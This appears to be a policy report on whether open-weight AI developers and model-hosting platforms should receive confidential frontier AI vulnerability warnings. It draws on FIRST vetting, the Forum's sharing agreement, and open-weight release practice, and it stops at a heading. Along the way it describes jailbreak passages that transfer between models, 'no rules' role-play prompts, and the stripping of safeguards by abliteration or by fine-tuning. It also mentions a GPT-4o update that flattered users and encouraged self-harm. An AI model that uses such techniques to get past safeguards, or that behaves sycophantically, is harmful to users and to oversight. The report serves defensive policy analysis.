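# Whether open-weight developers and model-hosting platforms belong in a frontier AI warning community

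## Who receives frontier AI warnings now

A frontier AI warning community is a vetted group of organisations that warn one another, early and in confidence, about flaws and dangerous capabilities in the most advanced AI models and attacks on them. The best-documented one belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many firms that handle powerful models are outside it. Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for downloading weights that others have published. Should firms like these receive the same warnings as the six members, and at the same time?

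Hardly anyone has written on that exact question. Security specialists have written a lot about how response teams share warnings, and the Forum has described its own arrangement in some detail. Most of what follows about Mistral or Hugging Face is inferred from those two kinds of sources.

### How security teams vet each other

The obvious precedent is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association of teams that deal with computer break-ins and product flaws. It had more than 820 member teams in more than 110 countries by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Members range from national emergency response teams to corporate groups at Google, Airbus and Samsung.

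Joining FIRST takes fifteen steps and an estimated seven months (FIRST, 2023). A candidate team must first find two full members to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the team's parent organisation. The team then scores itself on a standard maturity model. Eleven items have minimum scores, including the team's mandate, whom it serves, what it has the authority to do for them, and its code of conduct. The main sponsor must visit the team in person or by video and write a report. The secretariat and a membership committee then check the application, all member teams have a chance to object, and the board votes.

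Much of FIRST's membership process tests whether a team can keep information confidential. FIRST's guidance for site visits says the main reason for the visit is to protect the confidentiality of information that members share. The application form has compulsory questions about how the team handles confidential information and whether it uses the association's sharing labels. FIRST adjusts its expectations to the setting, and expects less of a university team than of a bank's. The procedure includes no question about whether the candidate's employer sells its products or gives them away. On paper, the security team of a model-hosting platform could meet these requirements.

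FIRST also looks for a contribution. Candidates must state what benefits they intend to bring, and sponsors must judge whether the team would be an asset. FIRST tells prospective members that the value of joining depends on the effort they put in. In December 2024, FIRST (2024) published a lighter process for organisations that have a valid interest but no response team. They can become associate members with one sponsor, and the process takes about two months.

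Membership does not entitle a team to everything the other teams know. The sender of a warning can limit how far recipients share it by adding a label from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. Under version 2.0, RED information is for the individual recipients only, so at a meeting it stays with the people in the room. AMBER lets recipients share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to colleagues who need to know. GREEN allows sharing within the wider community but not on public channels, and CLEAR sets no limit. Recipients need the sender's explicit permission to share a warning more widely than its label allows.

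The AMBER label matters most for AI models, because of the word "clients". FIRST defines clients as people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, and includes them so that they can protect themselves. A company that pays a cloud provider to run and secure a model for it is probably a client, but someone who only downloaded the model file probably isn't, because they receive no security service. So a developer or host holding an AMBER warning might be free to tell its paying customers but not most of the people running the model. This is an interpretation of the definition that FIRST has not ruled on, and a sender could always permit wider sharing.

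### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "sharing", "reporting" and "response" as if they were one activity. In a brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum separates them like this:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any incident | After an event, within a set period | While the incident is under way |
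| Direction | Many parties, both ways | Usually from a firm to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Reporting is normally a legal duty, while sharing is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, firms will tell competitors less about near misses if doing so also triggers a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum therefore wants near misses and early signals to go through voluntary channels, and formal reports to cover events that meet a defined threshold. In slides with the same title for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology two days later, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting."

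A separate body may take on some of the reporting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a self-regulator modeled on the one for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed The Information's report of the plan in late September without independent confirmation. The three companies then hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The plan would not replace a channel for confidential early notice.

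A firm hit by an attack, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, is an affected party and has a place in the response whether or not it belongs to a warning community. Membership affects what the firm hears before an attack.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure channels for safety information. Early on, Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models. In both cases the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to be notified. In March 2025, all member firms signed a voluntary agreement, announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information, which only member firms could receive at first.

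Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, so a warning might name an attacker or describe a method of attack. The last kind, which the Forum calls capabilities of concern, covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or a model acting on its own. These have no close equivalent in ordinary software security, because nothing is broken and there may be nothing to patch. A developer who hears about such an ability early can test its own models for it and perhaps hold back a release.

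In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as material shared through the channel. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. By May it was reporting concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of warnings, the delay between discovery and notice, or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another warned it. The Forum is also the only source for these claims, and its members fund it. The channel probably carries real material, but outsiders can't tell how much or how quickly.

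The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with a warning. The May brief lists nine permitted uses, including better threat detection, safer model development, evaluations, safeguards and safety research. Almost all of them concern the recipient's own models, systems or policies. The entry on vulnerability assessments, for example, covers finding and fixing gaps in an organisation's own systems. None of the nine is for alerting the people downstream who host, run or modify a model, though another clause or the sender's consent may allow it. This omission matters for a firm that has released its weights, because much of the problem then involves those people.

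### Six members, and how a seventh would get in

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three requirements for members. A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record on safety: public acknowledgement that frontier models pose risks, published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, review processes that can delay or stop a deployment, and support for outside research. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and helping to fund it for at least three years.

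The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A developer's model can therefore trail the leading models by some months and still qualify.

Membership fees could be an obstacle for smaller firms. These fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the later year, or $500,000 per firm if the six members paid equally. The report also lists one board member from each of the six, including Meta.

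None of the Forum's membership criteria mentions open or closed release. Mistral's eligibility would depend on whether it has a model better than any available a year ago. Hugging Face is a harder case because it mainly distributes other people's models, and it is unclear whether that counts as deploying them "at scale". Nvidia, the chipmaker, also develops models and would very likely meet the criterion on resources. None of the three is a member, but this is weak evidence that the Forum would refuse them, since they may never have applied.

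Six is the best available count of the Forum's members for late 2026. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six firms to a US House subcommittee on June 4, 2026 (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). As of September 2026, the Forum's news list showed no new members since Amazon and Meta in May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*).

The number of firms receiving warnings may grow beyond six, even if the Forum's membership does not. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Meserole described the arrangement to Congress as a "side agreement" to which all members are party, which suggests that a firm could sign it without joining the Forum. Mistral might be a candidate for such a pilot. Hugging Face seems likely to come later, because the Forum plans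 to start with "frontier AI companies".

### Open release is a decision about a model

The debate tends to divide firms into open and closed, and judging that division requires clear definitions. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fortune (2026) used much the same definition for Meta's earlier models. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, so access can change or end. A model-hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes other people's model files. An inference provider runs models, including open-weight ones, on its own servers and sells access to them. People make derivative models by altering released weights, for example by fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data), merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit on cheaper hardware.

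One firm can fill several of these roles and move between them quickly, as Meta did in 2026. On April 8 it released a closed model, Muse Spark. The model powered Meta's own assistant, and a few selected partners were to get a private preview. Fortune pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. On August 10 it released a new open-weight model and promised more soon, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

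Meta then released the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, announcing the model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework.

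Meta was a member of the Forum through all of this. It had joined in May 2024, when open weights were its normal way of releasing models, and it signed the agreement in March 2025. So the Forum let an open-weight developer into its warning community from the first day, and the question of whether such firms can ever belong has in a sense been settled for years. (Whether the arrangement has worked well with Meta inside is another matter, and there is no public evidence either way.)

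Other members besides Meta also release open models. Google has its Gemma models, Microsoft has its Phi models, and OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. These are mostly smaller than the firms' best closed systems, which makes them less worrying, but they can still be downloaded. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta also signed an open letter from Nvidia in favour of open weights (TechRadar, *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*). Microsoft later joined the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*), but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

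The Forum also includes only some of the platforms that host open-weight models. Meta offers the weights of Muse Spark Open through Hugging Face, Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Forum members, but Hugging Face is not. If Meta or anyone else found a serious flaw in the model and told only Forum members, Hugging Face would not receive the warning.

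Sorting firms into open and closed is therefore a poor membership rule. Banning firms that release weights would remove Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also banning firms that host other people's weights would remove Amazon, leaving only Anthropic. What a firm can do about a warning depends on which model it concerns and when it arrives. In April, Meta could have responded to a warning about Muse Spark by changing its own servers, but it has no such control over copies of Muse Spark Open on other people's machines.

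### Two claims to test

People who want to limit who receives warnings can argue that adding recipients would weaken trust. The Forum's May brief makes the general point that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value once participants fear penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive edge. Each added recipient is another possible source of leaks and another possible competitor. A drop in sharing would also be hard to detect, because firms do not announce that they are withholding a finding.

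Sharing warnings with open-weight developers is more complicated because some warnings may be about them. Meserole told Congress that certain rivals copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, without copying the safeguards, and that attackers can use such a copy without restriction once someone releases it openly. He was not talking about Mistral or Hugging Face, but a member with evidence about a suspicious open release may hesitate to share it with the platform that hosts the model.

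FIRST is some evidence that a community doesn't have to be tiny, though weaker evidence than its 820 teams might suggest. It vets teams for months, and a sender can still mark a warning RED and tell only four people. FIRST shows that a large membership can coexist with confidential warnings, but not that all 820 teams receive the sensitive ones.

The case for including more organizations is that a warning protects nobody unless it reaches someone who can act on it. The Forum also concedes part of this in its brief, where it cautions against sharing so little that information never reaches those who most need it because nobody has designated them to receive it. The strong version of the claim is that firms like Mistral and Hugging Face need full membership. The weaker version is only that somebody should tell them in time, by whatever route, and a phone call might be enough. Supporting the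 weaker version requires cases in which an outsider could have prevented harm with earlier notice, and supporting the stronger one also requires some reason to think that a narrower channel would not have been enough.

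## What an open-weight developer can do with a warning

Suppose a Forum member finds a short passage of text that, when pasted into a prompt, gets its model to answer dangerous requests that safety training taught it to refuse. The firm tests the passage on some competitors' models and finds that it works on those too, which makes the weakness a transferable flaw. The firm warns two of those developers in confidence. One runs a closed model, and the other published its model's weights three months ago.

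The example is invented, since the Forum has published no real one.

### The closed developer

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe a closed developer's options in some detail, drawing on how companies respond to computer break-ins. The developer can block particular users, limit how much anyone uses the model, filter its outputs, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down.

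In the invented example, the security team would reproduce the flaw, then search its logs to see whether anyone had already used the passage. If so, it could suspend those accounts. It could also filter out the passage and its obvious variants before they reach the model, perhaps on the same day. Attackers can reword a passage to get past a filter, so the team might switch off a few risky features while engineers retrain the model. Once the new version is ready, every user gets it automatically.

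Some responses are disruptive. In one scenario that O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people then use its model to run automated agents that destabilise a small country's government and search for trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for several months, exempting critical customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It also informs the Frontier Model Forum, which was about two months old when their paper came out.

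Developers have used some of these powers. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos 5, reportedly the most capable model for hacking and cyber defence. In July 2026 only a small number of enterprises could use it, according to Fortune (2026).

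*Deployment corrections* explicitly excludes open models because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them. Its first recommendation is that developers keep control over access to their models. A firm like Mistral could follow it only if it stopped publishing weights.

### The open-weight developer

An open-weight developer can begin responding to a warning much as any other developer would. It can reproduce the flaw, and if it also sells access to the model from its own servers, as Mistral does, it can add filters and suspend accounts there. Those measures don't cover copies of the model on other people's machines.

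| What the developer wants to do | Closed model | Copies of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| See whether anyone is using the flaw | Search its own logs | Wait for operators to report it |
| Block the flaw quickly | Add a filter on the server | Publish a filter that operators may install |
| Stop known attackers | Suspend their accounts | No means of doing so |
| Undo a bad release | Return all users to an older version | Take down the files, which stops only new downloads |
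| Repair the model | Replace it for everyone | Publish corrected weights, which users may or may not adopt |

A corrected version of a model helps only the people who install it. They have to download the new weights, check that their product still works and switch over. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version would probably also have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, because their copy doesn't include the correction.

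A separate filter is quicker to produce. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* mentions Meta's Llama Guard, a model that other developers can use to filter content in their own products. An operator can easily add or remove a filter without changing the main model, so it will protect a company that wants protection but won't stop someone who downloaded the model to misuse it.

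The developer can also issue an advisory, a public notice that tells users what is affected and what they should do. But attackers read advisories too, and if the flaw is transferable, an advisory about one model may reveal how to attack the models of firms that haven't finished their own repairs. Open-source software projects handle the same problem with embargoes, periods in which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret while developers prepare fixes.

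A private alert to the firms that host or run the model would be more discreet. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it worked closely with "inference partners and open-source maintainers" to prepare the July 2026 launch of its Kimi K3 model. A developer with such contacts could presumably use them to send a warning.

The developer might not have permission to pass a warning on, though, because the Forum's list of permitted uses does not include alerting people downstream. An advisory or a private alert would do that, and even a filter may reveal what it was built to catch. The developer could publish corrected weights without explaining them, but then few users would see a reason to switch quickly. If the agreement is that narrow, an open-weight member that receives a warning could have to ask the sender for permission before using its best responses.

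An open-weight developer cannot change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it cannot reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the files, which would make the model harder to find, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they have.

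How much this matters depends partly on how quickly users switch to new versions, and there appear to be no published figures on that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. New models therefore spread fast, but the figure doesn't show whether anyone stopped using the old ones. Inference providers' traffic, broken down by model version, would be much better evidence. Without it, it is reasonable to guess that users upgrade slowly, because a downloaded file doesn't update itself.

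Several groups have tried to fill the gap that *Deployment corrections* left. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024 and afterwards published 15 measures for open models, divided among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. One measure is for developers and hosts to decide in advance when they would stop offering a model or change its licence. Partnership on AI concedes that a developer can't shut down systems that others have built on its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests withdrawing a harmful model and offering a safer replacement, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Özcan and colleagues would put most of the effort before release, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

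These are sensible proposals, but none gives a developer power over a copy that someone else already has.

### Would the warning be wasted?

One could object that warning an open-weight developer achieves very little, because the developer can't recall a model it has released and becomes one more party that could leak the information.

The objection is stronger because safety training does so little to protect an open-weight model. Some developers have tried to make that training hard to remove, but according to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Someone who wants a model that never refuses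 can simply download one, so a secret jailbreak would give them almost no extra help, and fixing it would do almost nothing to stop them.

But many people run open-weight models on behalf of others. A company might, for example, build a customer-service assistant on Mistral's weights. An attacker can't retrain that assistant, and can only send it messages or perhaps plant text in a document it will read. The flaw is a real vulnerability for this company, which can respond by adding a filter, reducing the assistant's permissions, or temporarily switching to another model. An inference provider can do even more, because it sees the traffic of many customers at once. Partnership on AI similarly notes that hosting services that run models themselves can monitor use in ways that a site offering only downloads cannot.

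The value of the warning depends on how much of the model's use goes through operators who would act on it. In 2024, Partnership on AI considered the split between cloud and local use unclear. For the largest models, most use probably goes through such operators, because few people can run models that size at home. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. If a few dozen providers handle most of the traffic, a developer could contact all of them in a day. A small model that runs on a laptop is a much harder case, though it is also less likely to have dangerous abilities.

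Downstream users acted on a notice of this kind after an attack on Mistral's software in May 2026. A self-spreading program got malicious versions of Mistral's packages into npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. They were available for just over three hours, from 22:45 UTC on May 11 to 01:53 the next morning, according to the software company GitLab. A malicious version also appeared in PyPI, the Python registry, and ran as soon as a program on Linux loaded it. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) shows the PyPI project still in quarantine a week later.

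Mistral published an advisory on May 12 with the affected versions, the signs of infection and the steps to take. Other firms then gave their own advice. LiteLLM, a company whose software connects applications to many models, said in its *Security Update* that its product was unaffected. It also told users which file to look for and warned anyone who had loaded the bad version to treat every password and key on that machine as stolen.

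Nobody could recall the installed copies in this case either, but the notice was still useful. However, the comparison makes the open-weight developer's position look slightly better than it is. GitLab lists the earlier JavaScript versions as unaffected, so those users could fix the problem by going back one version. Earlier versions of a model may well share a flaw in how it responds to text.

### What Mistral publishes now

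In its *Security advisories*, Mistral AI promises a notice for any vulnerability or security event that may require customers to check something or take action. As of June 2026, it had published two. One covered the May attack. The other, from March, covered a flaw in Mistral AI Studio, the company's platform for building applications, that could let a malicious user reach files they shouldn't. Mistral AI (2026) rated the flaw 7.0 out of 10 for severity, listed the affected and corrected versions, and urged customers who run the software on their own machines to install the patch.

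Those customers are much like people who have downloaded a model, because Mistral can't update their copies and has to persuade them to do it. The main difference is that Mistral presumably knows who its customers are and can write to them, whereas it may not know who has downloaded a set of weights.

Neither advisory is about a model's behaviour. Perhaps no behavioural flaw needed action, but it seems more likely that Mistral doesn't consider jailbreaks a reason to issue an advisory. Known jailbreaks do work on its models. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a test of Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 using prompts that circulate online and tell a model to play a character without rules. The model resisted 52 of 256 attempts. An automated scanner scored the responses, so the exact rate may be off, but it is far below what a model that resists these prompts would achieve.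 The test ran on a copy served by Together AI, an inference provider, and such a provider could add a filter without waiting for Mistral.

Mistral's published safety policies were also limited in mid-2025. Özcan and colleagues found a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of the models' capabilities. They noted reports that Mistral had committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which encourages open-weight developers to add safeguards before release and to tell downstream users about risks.

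Mistral could still use a warning. It has a public advisory page with a standard format, and its customers expect to find instructions there. A notice about a model would list the affected weights, the known derivatives and a recommended filter, which looks like a small extension of what Mistral already does. A bigger obstacle is that Mistral would have to decide that flaws in its models belong on that page.

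### If the warning comes before release

Suppose the same warning arrives while the second developer is still preparing its model and nobody else has a copy. The developer can train the model to resist the passage, delay the launch while it does so, offer access through its own servers first, or decide not to publish the weights.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. To decide whether to release it, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and examined how dangerous the result was. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. This resembles what the UK AI Security Institute calls a full-access audit, in which testers can modify the model as an attacker would. Researchers on the institute's safeguards team rated full-access audits and filtering of training data as the two most important available measures,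 though the ratings are the team's best guesses rather than experimental results. Both measures have to happen before the weights are released.

A developer that offers a model on its own servers before releasing the weights has, for that period, the same control over it as a closed developer. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its servers on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered immediate access to its next model through Moonshot's services and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face. For about eleven days each time, Moonshot could apply filters, suspend accounts or cancel the release of the weights.

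Kimi K3's developer received something close to a real warning during the first of those periods. The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking abilities and published the results on July 23, four days before the weights were due to be released. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area. In one attempt out of ten, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

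Moonshot released the weights on July 27 as planned. That doesn't prove it ignored the warning, because some of the results were reassuring. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In the software test, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. A developer could reasonably go ahead with a release after reading these results. It is also unclear whether Moonshot heard the findings before they were published. The two institutes took only a week to produce a useful assessment, so an eleven-day preview is long enough for somebody to find a problem, but it is much less clear that the remaining four days are enough to fix it.

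### Removing the dangerous knowledge

Filtering training data takes much longer, but it could make the flaw less harmful. The developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before training the model. The passage would still defeat refusals, but the model could provide less information on that subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in August 2025) reports the best-known test of this idea on open models. (Kyle O'Brien, the first author, is a different person from Joe O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), some on the full data and others on data without texts related to biological threats.

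The filter first checked each document for words on a blocklist. Documents with two or more of those words went to a small classifier, which assessed whether the content was a problem. The procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

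The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. On a version of the test that doesn't offer a choice of answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

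A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool that finds it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining filtering with other defences, but nothing they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Their models were also small and much weaker than those a warning community would worry about.

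Kyle O'Brien (2026) now considers filtering alone insufficient for open weights and worries that the original paper "painted a too rosy picture". The paper had suggested that a model with a search tool would offer limited help to an attacker, who could search without it. That was plausible in 2025, when most people used models as chatbots, but it is less plausible now that models can carry out long pieces of work. O'Brien gives the example of already knowing how to code and still getting enormous help from AI agents.

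Results from other teams are also mixed. In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They are unsure about hacking, because attacking software and defending it require such similar knowledge. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

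Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from its training data and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That reduction is fairly small, and the model still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien also thought the results looked weak.

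The filter may have been applied too late. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with additional training. If that training started from K3's existing weights, the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its first and longest stage of training, and the filter could only affect what came afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* got its results by filtering from the beginning. A warning meant to influence the training data therefore has to arrive before that first stage starts, which could be many months before anyone outside the company hears about the model.

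### How much earlier is better

A warning is probably most useful to an open-weight developer before release, because the developer loses nearly all direct control over the model the day it publishes the weights. A closed developer also loses some options at launch, but it can still repair every copy. If a sender has a finding that matters to both and can reach only one of them this week, there is a good case for calling the open-weight developer that is about to publish.

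But what a developer can do before release depends on how much time is left. A year ahead, it can change the training data. With a month left, it can probably retrain the model against a particular jailbreak and test the result. With four days left, it can realistically only postpone the launch or accept the risk. Some flaws are also discovered only after thousands of people have used a model. Early warning is most promising for flaws that transfer between models, because another firm can discover them in its own model first.

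A delay also achieves less if another developer releases a similar model in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues noted that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI alone had received a warning about a dangerous ability and held its model back, the ability might have become available anyway. This is a reason to warn several open-weight developers, including some outside the Forum, rather than just the one that is a member.

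A sender can give priority to developers who are about to release only if it knows their release dates. Moonshot announced its dates publicly, but many developers keep theirs secret and won't want to reveal a launch to competitors to get warnings sooner. Sending each warning to all the relevant open-weight developers at once would avoid this problem.

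## What a model-hosting platform can do with a warning

Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI all distribute weights through Hugging Face, so a sender who wants to warn several open-weight developers might also want to tell the platform. Hugging Face can change what people find when they go to download a model, and it knows which accounts uploaded the copies, but it can't repair the models.

There are a lot of copies. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. In August the company counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese firm Alibaba. That is 2.6 times the total for Meta's models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Constellation Research, quoting the same count, puts Google's models at 82,506 derivatives and the growth in Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day. A slightly older dataset, Hugging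 Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, sorts them by type:

| Developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta (two accounts) | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |

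An adapter is a small file of changes that works only with the original weights. Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, so their users also need Qwen's own files and may get any flaws in those files.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, reports that 3,471 original uncensored models were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. These numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the firm's search results and nobody measured its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. Both counts are probably too low by now. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. Then a free tool called Heretic made it possible to uncensor a model with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

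### Removing or restricting a model

A platform's bluntest option is to take a model down. To do that, it must know which repository (the online folder holding the model's files) to remove and have a reason that fits its rules. Hugging Face's rules are largely about a model's purpose. Its content guidelines cover breaches of consent and models meant to cause harm. In 2024, Hugging Face told a US government agency that the models whose use it had limited included GPT-4chan, whose training led it to produce a disproportionate amount of harassing text, and models that imitated a person's voice or likeness without consent.

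Removing a model's safety training doesn't seem to break Hugging Face's rules by itself. In late October, the platform's list of trending models included an uncensored variant of Qwen3.8-27B with 1.73 million downloads, nearly a quarter as many as the original. The variant has "Uncensored" in its name, so Hugging Face would learn little from a confidential warning that it has no safeguards.

A warning about a capability of concern would be more informative but harder to act on. Suppose a Forum member finds that a popular open-weight model gives real help with biological weapons. Hugging Face would have to decide whether to remove a legitimate company's main product based on evidence it couldn't publish. Its 2024 comments suggest it would hesitate. In them, Hugging Face said that test results alone can miss the context in which people use a model, and that researchers still had to work out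 what counts as a critical vulnerability. Those comments are more than two years old, and the company may have firmer criteria now.

Taking down a repository also leaves other people's copies in place. An account called Triangle104 had published 936 compressed versions of uncensored models, 11% of those 10a Labs counted. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data (they don't say who removed them), but copies remained in circulation. Another account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, from which other people made about 1,800 compressed versions. Those versions would remain if Hugging Face deleted huihui-ai.

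In the same data, more than a thousand accounts produce uncensored models, but only three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, which are the ones that ordinary computers can run. A platform would affect far more copies by acting on those three than by pursuing the producers one at a time. The effect might not last, since compression is largely automatic and somebody else could take over.

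Gating is a milder measure that requires visitors to log in and request access before they can download the files. The platform or the uploader only needs to know which model to restrict, but the gate's effect depends on who approves the requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of ways to strip refusals out of models, put five of its own modified models behind a gate that approves every request automatically. The study acknowledges that this doesn't limit who can obtain the models. The author does get contact details for everyone who requests access, and can use them if a problem is discovered later.

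A platform can also leave a model up but make it harder to find by dropping it from search results and recommendations. Partnership on AI lists this among the penalties hosting services can use. Anyone who already has the model's address can still download it.

### Finding the copies

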